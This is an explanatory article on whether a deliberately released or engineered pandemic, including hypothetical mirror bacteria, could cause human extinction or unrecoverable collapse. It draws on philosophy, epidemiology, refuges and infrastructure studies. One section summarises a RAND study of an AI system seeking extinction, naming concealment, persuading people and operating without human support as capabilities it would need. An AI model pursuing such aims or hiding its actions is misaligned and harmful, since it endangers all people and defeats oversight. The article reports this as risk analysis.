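# Could a deliberately released pandemic be an existential risk?

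## What separates an existential catastrophe from a very deadly pandemic

A deliberately released pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of disease that a person, group or state starts on purpose. The pathogen may come from nature, or people may have altered or made it, which would make the pandemic an engineered one. Nobody is known to have caused a pandemic this way, but several states ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons. Over the past few decades, philosophers and risk researchers have asked whether a release could go beyond killing a great many people and permanently end humanity's prospects. Their estimates of the chance differ widely.

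Some of that disagreement is about biology and politics, and some is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. A pandemic could kill 90% of people without being one, though a pandemic that killed 10% could still lead to one.

### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in a 2013 paper described existential risks as threats of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life, or of "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction because an extinct species has no potential left.

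A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic were global catastrophes, but as far as anyone can tell, none of them was existential.

The trouble with the first definition lies in the word "potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries out the most literal reading, on which humanity's potential is the best future still open to it. That reading fails quickly. Imagine a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still open, so on the literal reading nothing has gone missing, which seems wrong. Greaves therefore prefers to work with expected value: list the possible futures, weight the value of each by its probability, and add them up. Write *E* for the expected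 value of humanity's future before some event. The event is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*(after the event) > α × (*E* − *E*(after immediate, painless extinction))

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. In words, the event has to cost most of what extinction would cost. The cut-off is arbitrary, but the formula does make clear that a death toll enters the test only through its effect on the future.

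### How deadly known pandemics have been

The worst pandemics on record give a sense of how much deadlier one would have to be to cause human extinction. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) collects the ranges given below for the Black Death and the 1918 flu. The COVID-19 figure is the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years.

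| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 30–60% of Europe, 17–45% of the world |
| Influenza, 1918 | 50–100 million | 3–5% of the world |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | about 15 million | about 0.2% of the world |

Estimates of the Black Death's toll are uncertain, and some put the share of the world's population killed nearer 10%. Even the highest estimate leaves more than half of humanity alive. If a pandemic killed 45% of today's population of a little over 8 billion, about 4.5 billion people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1980. Europe had recovered from the Black Death by the sixteenth century, according to a review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books.

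Nobody designed these pandemics to be as deadly as possible, so they are a weak guide to what an engineered pathogen might do. But they do show how much deadlier a pandemic would have to be to cause extinction. A disease twice as deadly as the highest estimate for the Black Death would still leave one person in ten alive.

### Why the last one percent might matter most

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether that remaining fraction deserves special attention. Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and the war that kills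 everyone.

Parfit thought that killing the last 1% of people would be a greater loss than killing the first 99%, though he guessed that most people would disagree. With today's population, the first 99% is about 8.1 billion people and the last 1% is about 80 million, so the first step would kill 99 times as many. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and their descendants could go on for a very long time. Killing the survivors too would prevent every later generation from existing, along with nearly all the happiness and achievement that humanity might ever have had.

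The argument holds only if the survivors recover, if the future is long and good on balance, and if it is a loss when someone never gets to exist, even though that person is not around to suffer it.

Many philosophers do not accept the last of these. On the opposing view, extinction is terrible mainly because it kills everyone now alive, so a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone is nearly as bad. "Person-affecting" theories of ethics, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, tend to support this view, though Greaves observes that it is not obvious what they imply about extinction. Theories that put the relief of suffering far above the creation of happiness also tend to weaken Parfit's conclusion. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects on more practical grounds that if the whole far future gets full weight, people alive today owe it almost unlimited sacrifices,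 and the duty to prevent extinction crowds out concern for disasters that would ruin only the next few centuries.

Parfit's argument also depends on humanity having a vast future. The same reviewer uses a toy model in which every century has equal value and humanity has a one-in-six chance of dying out in each. The expected future is then worth only six centuries. In a similar calculation on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, a constant risk of 20% per century caps the value of reducing this century's risk at five times the value of a single century. That is still a lot to lose, but anyone who thinks humanity is in this much danger needs a reason to expect the danger to fall before claiming that extinction would forfeit trillions of lives.

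Parfit was right about what most people would say. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public a version of his question, with a death toll of 80% instead of 99%. Among people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in a British sample and 19% in an American one thought the second step was bigger. When the researchers reminded people that survivors could go on to a long future, the shares rose to 50% and 39%. When they said this future would be better than the present in every way, the shares reached 77% and 67%. In another version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, and 47% of the British respondents thought the second step was bigger (the rise in the American sample was too small to be sure of).

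So a good part of the popular resistance to Parfit seems to come from people thinking about the victims and not about what follows. This doesn't show that Parfit is right, since respondents to the most favourable version had to assume that the future is wonderful. Some people also don't think extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which about two thirds of respondents in the United States and 70% in China said that extinction within the next hundred years would be a bad outcome. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

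Greaves remarks that people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to accept that a permanent, technologically enforced tyranny would be, because it would harm people who do exist.

### Two levels of disaster

Parfit's middle case assumes that the survivors recover. Beckstead questions that assumption in an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). He sorts disasters by their immediate toll so that his terms don't presuppose whether survivors recover. A Level 1 event is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a Level 2 event is such a chain that ends in extinction. The 1918 influenza falls short of Level 1, and the Black Death reaches it only on the higher estimates.

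Level 2 events are existential by definition. Beckstead claims that Level 1 events might be too, and that they contribute about as much to the total danger. He multiplies the probability of each kind of event by the chance that it does permanent damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a Level 1 pandemic is a hundred times likelier than a Level 2 pandemic, and that one Level 1 pandemic in a hundred does permanent damage. The two kinds would then contribute equally to the risk of permanent damage, so it would be odd to plan only for Level 2.

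The conclusion that the two levels are roughly equal depends on the second number, which nobody knows. Beckstead guesses that full recovery is considerably more likely than not. He still takes the possibility of failed recovery seriously because historians and economists disagree about what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, and no disaster of this size has struck since that progress began. He compares humanity to a sapling tended by someone who has never grown one. Cutting off 40% of its branches might do no lasting harm, but the gardener has no grounds for confidence. This uncertainty is a good reason not to put the chance of failed recovery confidently at zero. It doesn't establish whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the two levels are roughly equal only if it is much closer to one in ten. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Beckstead quotes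 for the other side, thought that humans are adaptable enough, and have enough stocked bunkers, for the species to survive even "superviruses".

### Three routes from a release to a permanent loss

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form. A released pandemic could in principle lead to any of them.

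Extinction requires that the disease and its aftermath leave no population able to sustain itself. Unrecoverable collapse is a loss of civilisation that survivors and their descendants never reverse. Greaves gives the example of a pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology. The disease does not need to reach everyone to cause such a collapse, but something has to prevent successful rebuilding for as long as humans last, which is a very long time.

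The remaining route is takeover, in which one actor gains lasting control over the world's people and resources against the will of the rest. Takeover is the most plausible way for a pandemic to produce Ord's third outcome, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the future under that control were poor. A ruler who seized the world and governed it well would not have destroyed most of humanity's potential.

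One route can also lead to another. Beckstead describes a possible case in which a disaster stalls scientific progress for a long time, an authoritarian regime establishes itself during the stall, and technology later makes the regime's power permanent.

In that sketch, the regime need not have had anything to do with the disaster. The actor who releases a pathogen may not be the one who gains from it, and this matters more for takeover than for the other routes. A cult that wanted everyone dead might kill a tenth of the world's population and so give emergency powers to a government it hated. A state might release a disease to weaken a rival but end up benefiting a third country. A search for people who want to rule the world and could also start a pandemic would therefore miss some of the paths to takeover. The fact that someone profited from a pandemic is also poor evidence that they caused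 it.

### Three test cases

Suppose first that a pandemic kills 90% of humanity and that civilisation takes 300 years to recover. This would be by far the worst event in history, but it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one because the loss is temporary. This holds even on pessimistic assumptions about the future. If the three centuries of recovery count for nothing in the toy model with a one-in-six chance of extinction per century, humanity loses about 42% of its expected future, which is below even the more lenient of Greaves's thresholds. If the future is likely to be long, the loss is a tiny fraction of one percent. Survivors in the first year would not know that recovery was coming, so from their perspective the pandemic would have created a serious existential risk, and it would become clear only later that humanity had escaped it.

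Suppose a pandemic kills 10% of humanity, a little over 800 million people, and a permanent world tyranny follows. Lower estimates of the Black Death's toll are about the same share of humanity. If life under the tyranny is bleak for most people, this is an existential catastrophe because the regime is permanent. The same regime would not qualify if it were certain to fall after eighty years. People living under such a regime could seldom tell whether it was permanent. Greaves describes a dictatorship in which only the inner circle knows that no revolt can succeed, while everyone else reasonably hopes for one. In her view, the catastrophe happens when the dictators take power, not when the public learns the truth.

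In the last case, everyone dies except a group too small to persist. It makes more sense to date the catastrophe to the pandemic than to the last survivor's death, which might come decades later, because humanity would already have lost its long-term future when the outbreak ended. Beckstead's phrase "continuous chain of events" puts the case in Level 2 for the same reason. If the group had a 1% chance of growing into a lasting population, the pandemic would still count as an existential catastrophe, because about 99% of the expected future would be lost, as it would be under the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling.

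## Whether a pandemic could kill everyone

For a released disease to cause human extinction, four things have to happen. The disease has to reach every human population large enough to sustain the species. It has to kill nearly everyone it infects. Medicine and public health have to fail to stop it in time. The survivors have to be too few or too scattered for the species to continue. If any one of these doesn't happen, humans survive, perhaps in terrible circumstances.

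Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have already happened. Someone who gave each step a one-in-ten chance without considering the others would get one in ten thousand, which is too low if the steps tend to happen together. A disease that has spread past every quarantine on the mainland, for example, is more likely than most to reach the islands as well. A deliberate release strengthens this link, because whoever made the pathogen may have been trying to meet all the conditions. The chain is therefore more useful for identifying possible obstacles than for calculating a risk.

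### Reaching everyone and killing nearly everyone

Let *N* be the world's population (about 8.2 billion), *r* the share of people whom the disease infects, and *f* the share of infected people who die. The number of survivors is then

*N* × (1 − *r* × *f*)

The formula leaves out deaths from hunger, violence and the failure of hospitals. Counting only deaths from the disease, a pandemic that infected 95% of humanity and killed everyone it infected would leave 410 million people alive. One that infected everyone and killed 90% would leave 820 million. Both *r* and *f* have to be extremely close to 1 for the number of survivors to approach zero.

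In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie think extinction from disease is improbable but still worth paying to prevent. To kill everyone, they write, a disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome the rare genetic resistance that some people carry. Natural selection could also work against the deadliest diseases, because a strain that kills its hosts quickly often has fewer chances to spread.

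They reply first that disease has wiped out other species, mostly amphibians but also a species of rat on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. It has also come close to destroying whole peoples. After Europeans brought new diseases to North America, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The rat lived on one small, remote island, whereas humans live on every continent. The rat is also the only mammal whose extinction researchers have firmly traced to disease, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes in his essay series *Exaggerating the risks* (2023). The losses in North America were regional, and the same peoples also suffered war and displacement. If a pandemic killed 98% of people worldwide, about 164 million would remain. Still, the figures show that a population can lose a far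 larger share of its members than Europe lost to the Black Death, even on the highest estimates of Europe's losses.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also argue that each of the worst properties possible in a disease already exists in nature. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community. No known disease combines such properties, and they think evolution is unlikely to produce one that does, but they worry that biotechnology might.

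A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that one disease could combine such extreme properties. Biological properties trade off against one another, so changing one often spoils another. A cheetah can run at 100 kilometres an hour and a blue whale can weigh more than 100 tonnes, but it doesn't follow that a 100-tonne animal could run that fast. Nobody has shown whether the extreme combination is possible in a disease. It would also be very hard to know in advance that a new disease would behave as intended in every climate and population, since no group can rehearse a pandemic.

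The history of biological weapons gives some support to scepticism. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, and Thorstad quotes an expert on it who concluded that twenty years of work had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. But the Soviet programme sought military weapons, and an army has little use for a disease that also kills its own side. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of no state programme that ever tried to make a weapon capable of threatening the whole species. Past biological weapons disappointed the people who built them, but that is weaker evidence about what somebody with a different aim could do with the technology of 2080. A commenter on Thorstad's essay similarly argued that amateur biology might be harmless today but dangerous later in the century, and that no evidence of the danger could exist until then.

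The fossil record is good evidence about the risk from natural pandemics, but not from engineered ones. Ord argues that humans and similar species have lasted too long for natural extinction risks to be above about 0.1% per century, and Thorstad agrees that the record suggests a low risk. But an engineered pandemic would be a new kind of event, so we can't infer how bad it would be from two hundred thousand years without one.

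### Outpacing the response

A disease with the required properties would still have to spread despite efforts to stop it, and COVID-19 gives sceptics recent evidence that such efforts can work. Thorstad cites an estimate that restrictions on movement and contact in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. Vaccines followed within a year, and Thorstad calls this the first time that developing an effective vaccine ended a global pandemic in real time.

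Stopping a global catastrophe would require most large countries to respond successfully, but a single country could prevent human extinction by keeping the disease out or vaccinating its people in time. A government that handled COVID-19 badly might do better against a disease that was obviously killing most of the people it infected, if only because people would stay at home without being persuaded.

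COVID-19 is limited evidence about deadlier pandemics, though. It killed a small minority of the people it infected, so power stations, farms and laboratories kept running while researchers worked on vaccines. A disease that killed most of the people it infected might leave those workplaces empty as workers died or stayed away out of fear. China's restrictions only delayed most infections, and the virus spread rapidly through the country once the government lifted the controls in late 2022. The delay was valuable because vaccines and treatments arrived in the meantime. Without them, the restrictions would have had to continue indefinitely to prevent those infections.

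Whether advances in biology will help defenders more than attackers is disputed. Far more people work on curing diseases than on causing them, and any science advanced enough to produce an extinction-level pathogen would presumably produce better vaccines too. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that better diagnostics, treatments and surveillance could cut the risk of extinction by many orders of magnitude, but they also think the cost and skill needed for an attack could fall so far that defence can't keep up. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to succeed everywhere, so defenders could prevent it by succeeding in one place. This is nearly the reverse of what people often say about terrorism, that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

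### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025, the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which asks whether an AI system could kill every human if that were its aim. The first author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They did not consider whether an AI system would ever attempt to kill everyone, and they did not count a collapse of society that left survivors as extinction.

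The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but not nuclear war. Even if every warhead in the world exploded, they thought, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the winter that followed. For a pandemic, they judged that deliberate design could probably push lethality close to 100% and that an AI system could ensure rapid worldwide spread. They still thought extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

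The reason is partly arithmetic. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, since 0.01% of 8.2 billion is 820,000. The same sum for other death tolls looks like this:

| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 100,000 |
| 99% | 82 million | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
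| 99.99% | 820,000 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 1 |

The right-hand column shows why the figure of 800,000 survivors is less reassuring than it seems. If survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred of them, most of them strangers to one another, with no working water supply. They would have to find each other to form a population. Many would, because people look for company and the roads would still be there. But if 99.9999% of people died, the worldwide total would be a poor guide to humanity's chances, because 8,200 people spread over the whole planet might never form a group large enough to last.

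Members of isolated communities, by contrast, survive because the disease doesn't reach them, so they stay together, with their families, farms and doctors. Making a disease deadlier raises *f* in the earlier formula but doesn't affect people outside *r*. That is why the RAND team saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction. Vermeer writes that some communities would inevitably cut themselves off if a disease threatened the species, and an AI system trying to cause extinction would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

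The team therefore concluded that the system would need four things: extinction as an objective, control over the physical means of causing it, the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what was happening, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last ability because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and someone or something would then have to kill the survivors. Human attackers would face the same problem, since cult members who died in their own pandemic could not hunt down the people who survived it.

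The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such risks, objected to RAND's conclusions. It replied that an AI system that had already taken lasting control could spend any length of time dealing with isolated groups. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a pandemic alone could kill everyone. In that scenario the takeover comes first, and humanity may have lost its future before any disease appears.

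Hunger, war and disorder could also kill people whom the disease spared. In one calculation, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, as a rough guess, that one in ten attacks with more than 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects. There is a decent case that this is too high. The more people a pandemic killed, the more stored food there would be for each survivor, and armies with few soldiers left would struggle to fight wars across the globe. A nuclear war on top of a pandemic would be far worse, though it isn't obvious why a pandemic would lead to one. These dangers also mostly threaten places that depend on long supply chains, so a self-reliant community on a remote island would be less exposed.

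### How many people the species needs

Conservation biologists define the *minimum viable population* as the smallest number of individuals that has a high chance of surviving for a long time, such as a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years. Below that size, a population can die out from bad luck that a large one would survive. A storm or failed harvest may kill too many people, or a generation may have too few girls. Over time, inbreeding also makes inherited disorders common.

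Published estimates of the smallest population that could survive vary widely. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. The total population has to be larger, since not everyone has children. In 2007 Lochran Traill, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook pooled estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200. Some estimates for humans come from studies of hypothetical starships on voyages lasting many generations. The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated in 2014 that such a voyage would need 14,000 to 44,000 people, while Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 could be enough.

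Much of the gap between the estimates comes from their assumptions. Marin and Beluffi assume that their 98 travellers follow strict rules about who may have children with whom. Smith wanted a population with plenty of genetic variety that could also recover from a disaster on the way. Vermeer puts the number of people needed to revive the species at a few thousand, and Ord cites estimates of up to roughly 7,000.

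The choice of estimate hardly changes how lethal a disease must be to cause extinction. If the species needs 7,000 people to survive, a disease has to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, assuming, generously, that the survivors can all find one another. If it needs 40,000, the figure is still above 99.999%. The choice matters much more for judging whether a particular group would be enough. About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, which might be enough on the lower estimates, but they depend on outside supplies and have few children with them.

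Real founding groups have sometimes been tiny. In 1790, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesians who came with them, fewer than thirty people in all, settled Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. Nearly 200 people lived there by 1856, even though most of the men had died violently in the first few years. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one success how many similar groups disappeared, and two generations is a short time compared with the thousand years in the definition.

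### Islands as refuges

New Zealand has about 5 million people, over a hundred times the highest of these estimates. If a pandemic killed everyone outside the country, 99.9% of humanity would be dead, but the species would be in no immediate danger of dying out. In a 2020 paper in *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, using such features as population, remoteness and self-sufficiency. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland, with the others well behind. Boyd and Wilson argue that such places could preserve enough people and technical skill to help rebuild the world, and that governments should prepare for this role.

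Some islands have kept pandemics out. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and nobody there died of the influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where the authorities let passengers land from an infected ship, the disease killed about a fifth of the population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie are right that the 1918 influenza reached virtually every human community, but the exceptions matter most when the question is whether a pandemic could kill everyone. During COVID-19, New Zealand eliminated local transmission in 2020 and had vaccinated most adults before the virus spread widely there in early 2022. Several small Pacific states had no local outbreak until 2022. However, the virus reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020, so distance without strict controls is not much protection.

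None of these places was completely isolated. Cargo ships kept bringing fuel, medicines and machine parts to New Zealand throughout the pandemic. If the rest of the world were dying, the ships would stop, which would remove the main route for infection but also cut off supplies. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but its farms run on diesel, and it has imported all its refined fuel since its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Iceland has abundant hydroelectric and geothermal power but imports much of its food. The shortages would be severe and might kill many people, but they seem unlikely to kill everyone in a country of several million with good soil and plenty of rain.

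How long an island refuge would have to stay closed depends on where the disease can survive. If it lives only in people, it loses its means of spreading as they die or become immune, and the island has to stay closed for perhaps a few years. If it also persists in animals, the island may have to stay closed for generations, or until its own scientists produce a vaccine. People with boats would also try to reach any country known to be safe, and its government would have to turn them away, including its own citizens, for as long as the danger lasted. American Samoa managed something like this for well over a year in the age of steamships.

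The number of possible refuges matters as well as the quality of each. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. But if there is also a 10% chance of something that would make every refuge fail at once, such as an infection that reached all of them before anyone noticed, the chance that all ten fail rises to a little over 10%, and adding another ten refuges would hardly change it. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone who doubts that a pandemic could kill everyone should focus less on the number of refuges and more on what could make them all fail.

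A disease that spreads from person to person has few ways to reach every isolated refuge. It could spread there before anyone detected it, or an attacker could deliberately target the refuges, though that would require an organisation that can still act while the world around it collapses. Isolation seems likely to hold somewhere, which is a better reason to expect the species to survive than any supposed limit on how deadly a disease can be.

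### Mirror life

Closing borders protects well against a disease that people carry, but it would help much less against an organism that could live and multiply in the wild. This is why mirror life is the strongest challenge to the view that human extinction from a biological threat is close to impossible.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Mirror life would be a self-replicating organism built from the opposite forms. None exists, and nobody can yet make one. The WHO (2026) distinguishes mirror life from individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and are not a focus of its concern. Researchers hope to use some of these molecules as medicines.

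In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, invading many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had spent years working towards creating mirror life. Two of them explained in a 2025 article for Think Global Health that immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape and might fail to notice reversed ones, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might have little effect on mirror bacteria. The group thought that such organisms could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

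If they are right, most of the obstacles described so far would matter much less. The organism would not need people to carry it, so it would not die out as people did. A refuge would have to last permanently, since it might never be safe to leave. Crops and livestock could die too, so people who escaped infection might starve. Antibiotics would help individual patients but could not clear an infected landscape. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, John Glass said that he and his co-authors had found no countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

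However, the warning does not predict human extinction. It covers a substantial fraction of species rather than all of them, and "cannot rule out" gives no estimate of how likely the outcome is. Even on a badly damaged planet, some people might live in sealed buildings and grow food under cover, although they would need to keep a fair amount of industry running.

Other scientists doubt the premises. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He was also unconvinced by the case for raising the alarm so early. The British government's chief scientific adviser convened a group of experts on the question in January 2025, and the Government Office for Science published the notes as *Mirror life* (2025). The experts thought mirror organisms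 were at least decades away, though a breakthrough could speed things up. They also noted that the reversed chemistry that hides a bacterium from the immune system might prevent it from doing some of the things that make bacteria harmful; nobody knows how these effects would balance.

Speakers at a two-day workshop in Washington in September 2025 still disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be in nature, and one said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion but does not claim to represent a consensus. Participants wanted to know whether mirror organisms could survive outside a laboratory and whether natural predators could eat them. Studies of how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules could reduce some of the uncertainty. But the British experts thought that many of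 the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life was created, which the scientists who issued the warning want to prevent.

The scenario that most weakens the sceptic's argument also has the least direct evidence behind it, so it is not an established route to extinction. But islands, vaccines and the history of plague don't rule it out, because they are evidence about a different kind of threat.

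Experts have agreed more readily on what to do about mirror life than on how dangerous it is. The warning, "Confronting risks of mirror life", proposed that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, that funders should refuse to support attempts, and that work on useful mirror molecules should continue. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement to the same effect after a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025. An article in Think Global Health said that, as far as its two authors knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The British experts also wanted to prevent the development of replicating mirror organisms, but they opposed a ban on all mirror research, which they thought would leave the country less able to manage the risks.

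The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since confirmed that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before the technology becomes possible. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded in *mSphere* that making mirror organisms could not be justified. Their conclusion carries some weight because they do not habitually oppose risky research. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, calls them fierce supporters of gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities.

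RAND returned to the subject in July 2026 with *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). It argues that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. It also recommends working with China on shared restraint and keeping countermeasures only as a limited fallback. Governments had not yet set out their own policies as of that month, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

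## Whether the survivors could rebuild

A pandemic that left survivors could still end civilisation permanently. That depends on whether states and industry broke down, whether the breakdown then killed the remaining survivors, and whether later generations regained an industrial civilisation. These questions are separate, since power grids could fail worldwide without bringing humanity near extinction. People could also farm by hand for ten thousand years without ever rebuilding industry, even if they were in no special danger of extinction.

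### When workers stay away

A disease leaves power stations, waterworks and railways undamaged, but they need people to run them. *Pandemic Impacts to Lifeline Critical Infrastructure*, a study by the Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis for the US Department of Homeland Security, attributes the harm to the loss of these workers. Essential services also depend on one another. Water pumps need electricity, power stations need fuel and spare parts, and the drivers who deliver these need food. If the taps run dry, people can't wash or flush toilets, so more of them fall ill and fewer can work to restore the supply. A failure like this could kill more people than the disease, including many who never caught it.

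*How resilient is the United States' food system to pandemics?* (Huff, Beyeler and colleagues, 2015) modelled how worker absences affect food supplies and found that losing more than a quarter of the workforce could cause widespread shortages. COVID-19 never kept close to that share of American workers at home through illness, although an early forecast in the Synergia Foundation's *COVID-19 and Threats to Critical Infrastructure* put possible absence as high as 20–50%. In early January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading fastest, about 8.8 million Americans told the Census Bureau that they were off work because they had COVID-19 or were caring for someone who did. That was 5–6% of the number in employment.

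Absence was much higher in some workplaces. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that month that more than 20% of its distribution centre staff were absent, and shops ran short of food. Itzwerth (2022), in *Omicron exposes critical infrastructure dependencies in Australia*, warned that people had noticed the effect on supplies but not the risk to power, transport and the internet. Those systems kept running, so Omicron shows that absence can strain an economy but gives little indication of how much absence would break it.

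A deadlier disease would also keep healthy people at home, which could damage services more than the deaths would. Suppose a town of 1,000 people needs 100 workers to supply it with food and water. If half the town dies, including half the workers, 50 workers have to supply 500 people, the same ratio as before. If nobody dies but half the workers stay at home, 50 workers have to supply all 1,000.

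Two commenters on an essay by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), disagree about whether industry would collapse after a pandemic that killed half of humanity. One thinks it makes no sense to expect this, because the survivors could run the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations. By this commenter's figures, the bare necessities of food and energy take up only about 5% of the world economy, so there would be plenty of people to retrain. The other replies that workers would not turn up at all while a disease was killing half the population. This commenter had looked into replacing them with soldiers and thought it did not look feasible.

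Much depends on whether essential workers would feel safe enough to go to work. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026) estimated how much high-grade protective equipment would be available and how much these workers would need. They ran the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and also interviewed experts. They concluded that the equipment quickly available would fall far short of the need. That is a good reason to expect serious absence, although it doesn't establish that absence would cause whole countries to collapse.

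Rodriguez is fairly optimistic. She defines the collapse of civilisation as nearly all the world's critical systems, including government, failing at once for more than six months. One expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to fail once 40% of people are dead or not working, but she could not find a written source for the figure. Most of the experts she spoke to thought that systems might fail across a region for a while, but that a worldwide failure was extremely unlikely if half of humanity died.

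The main reason for doubt is that modern systems save money by sharing their reserves. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which volunteers managed simulated power companies, each supplying ten cities. Volunteers who could move spare power between cities were 35 times as likely to black out all ten. A pandemic would strain every country at once, so countries would have little to spare for their neighbours. I expect long failures in many places, and some governments might collapse as well, but four billion survivors would probably keep the power on in some places.

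### Whether a collapse would kill the survivors

Rodriguez then supposes that civilisation does collapse, and asks whether humans would die out within about a generation. She works through three cases.

| Killed at the start | Other damage | Survivors | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
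| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure, a more severe temporary cooling | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Only the mildest case involves a pandemic alone, and even that would be horrific if services failed everywhere. Stored food and other goods would support billions of people for only a few months to a year. Rodriguez expects the survivors to fight over these supplies until perhaps 10 to 100 million people were left. The collapse would then kill nearly as many people as the disease. The commenter who doubts that industry would stop also strongly rejects this estimate, partly because survivors could eat a billion cattle and the crops already in the fields.

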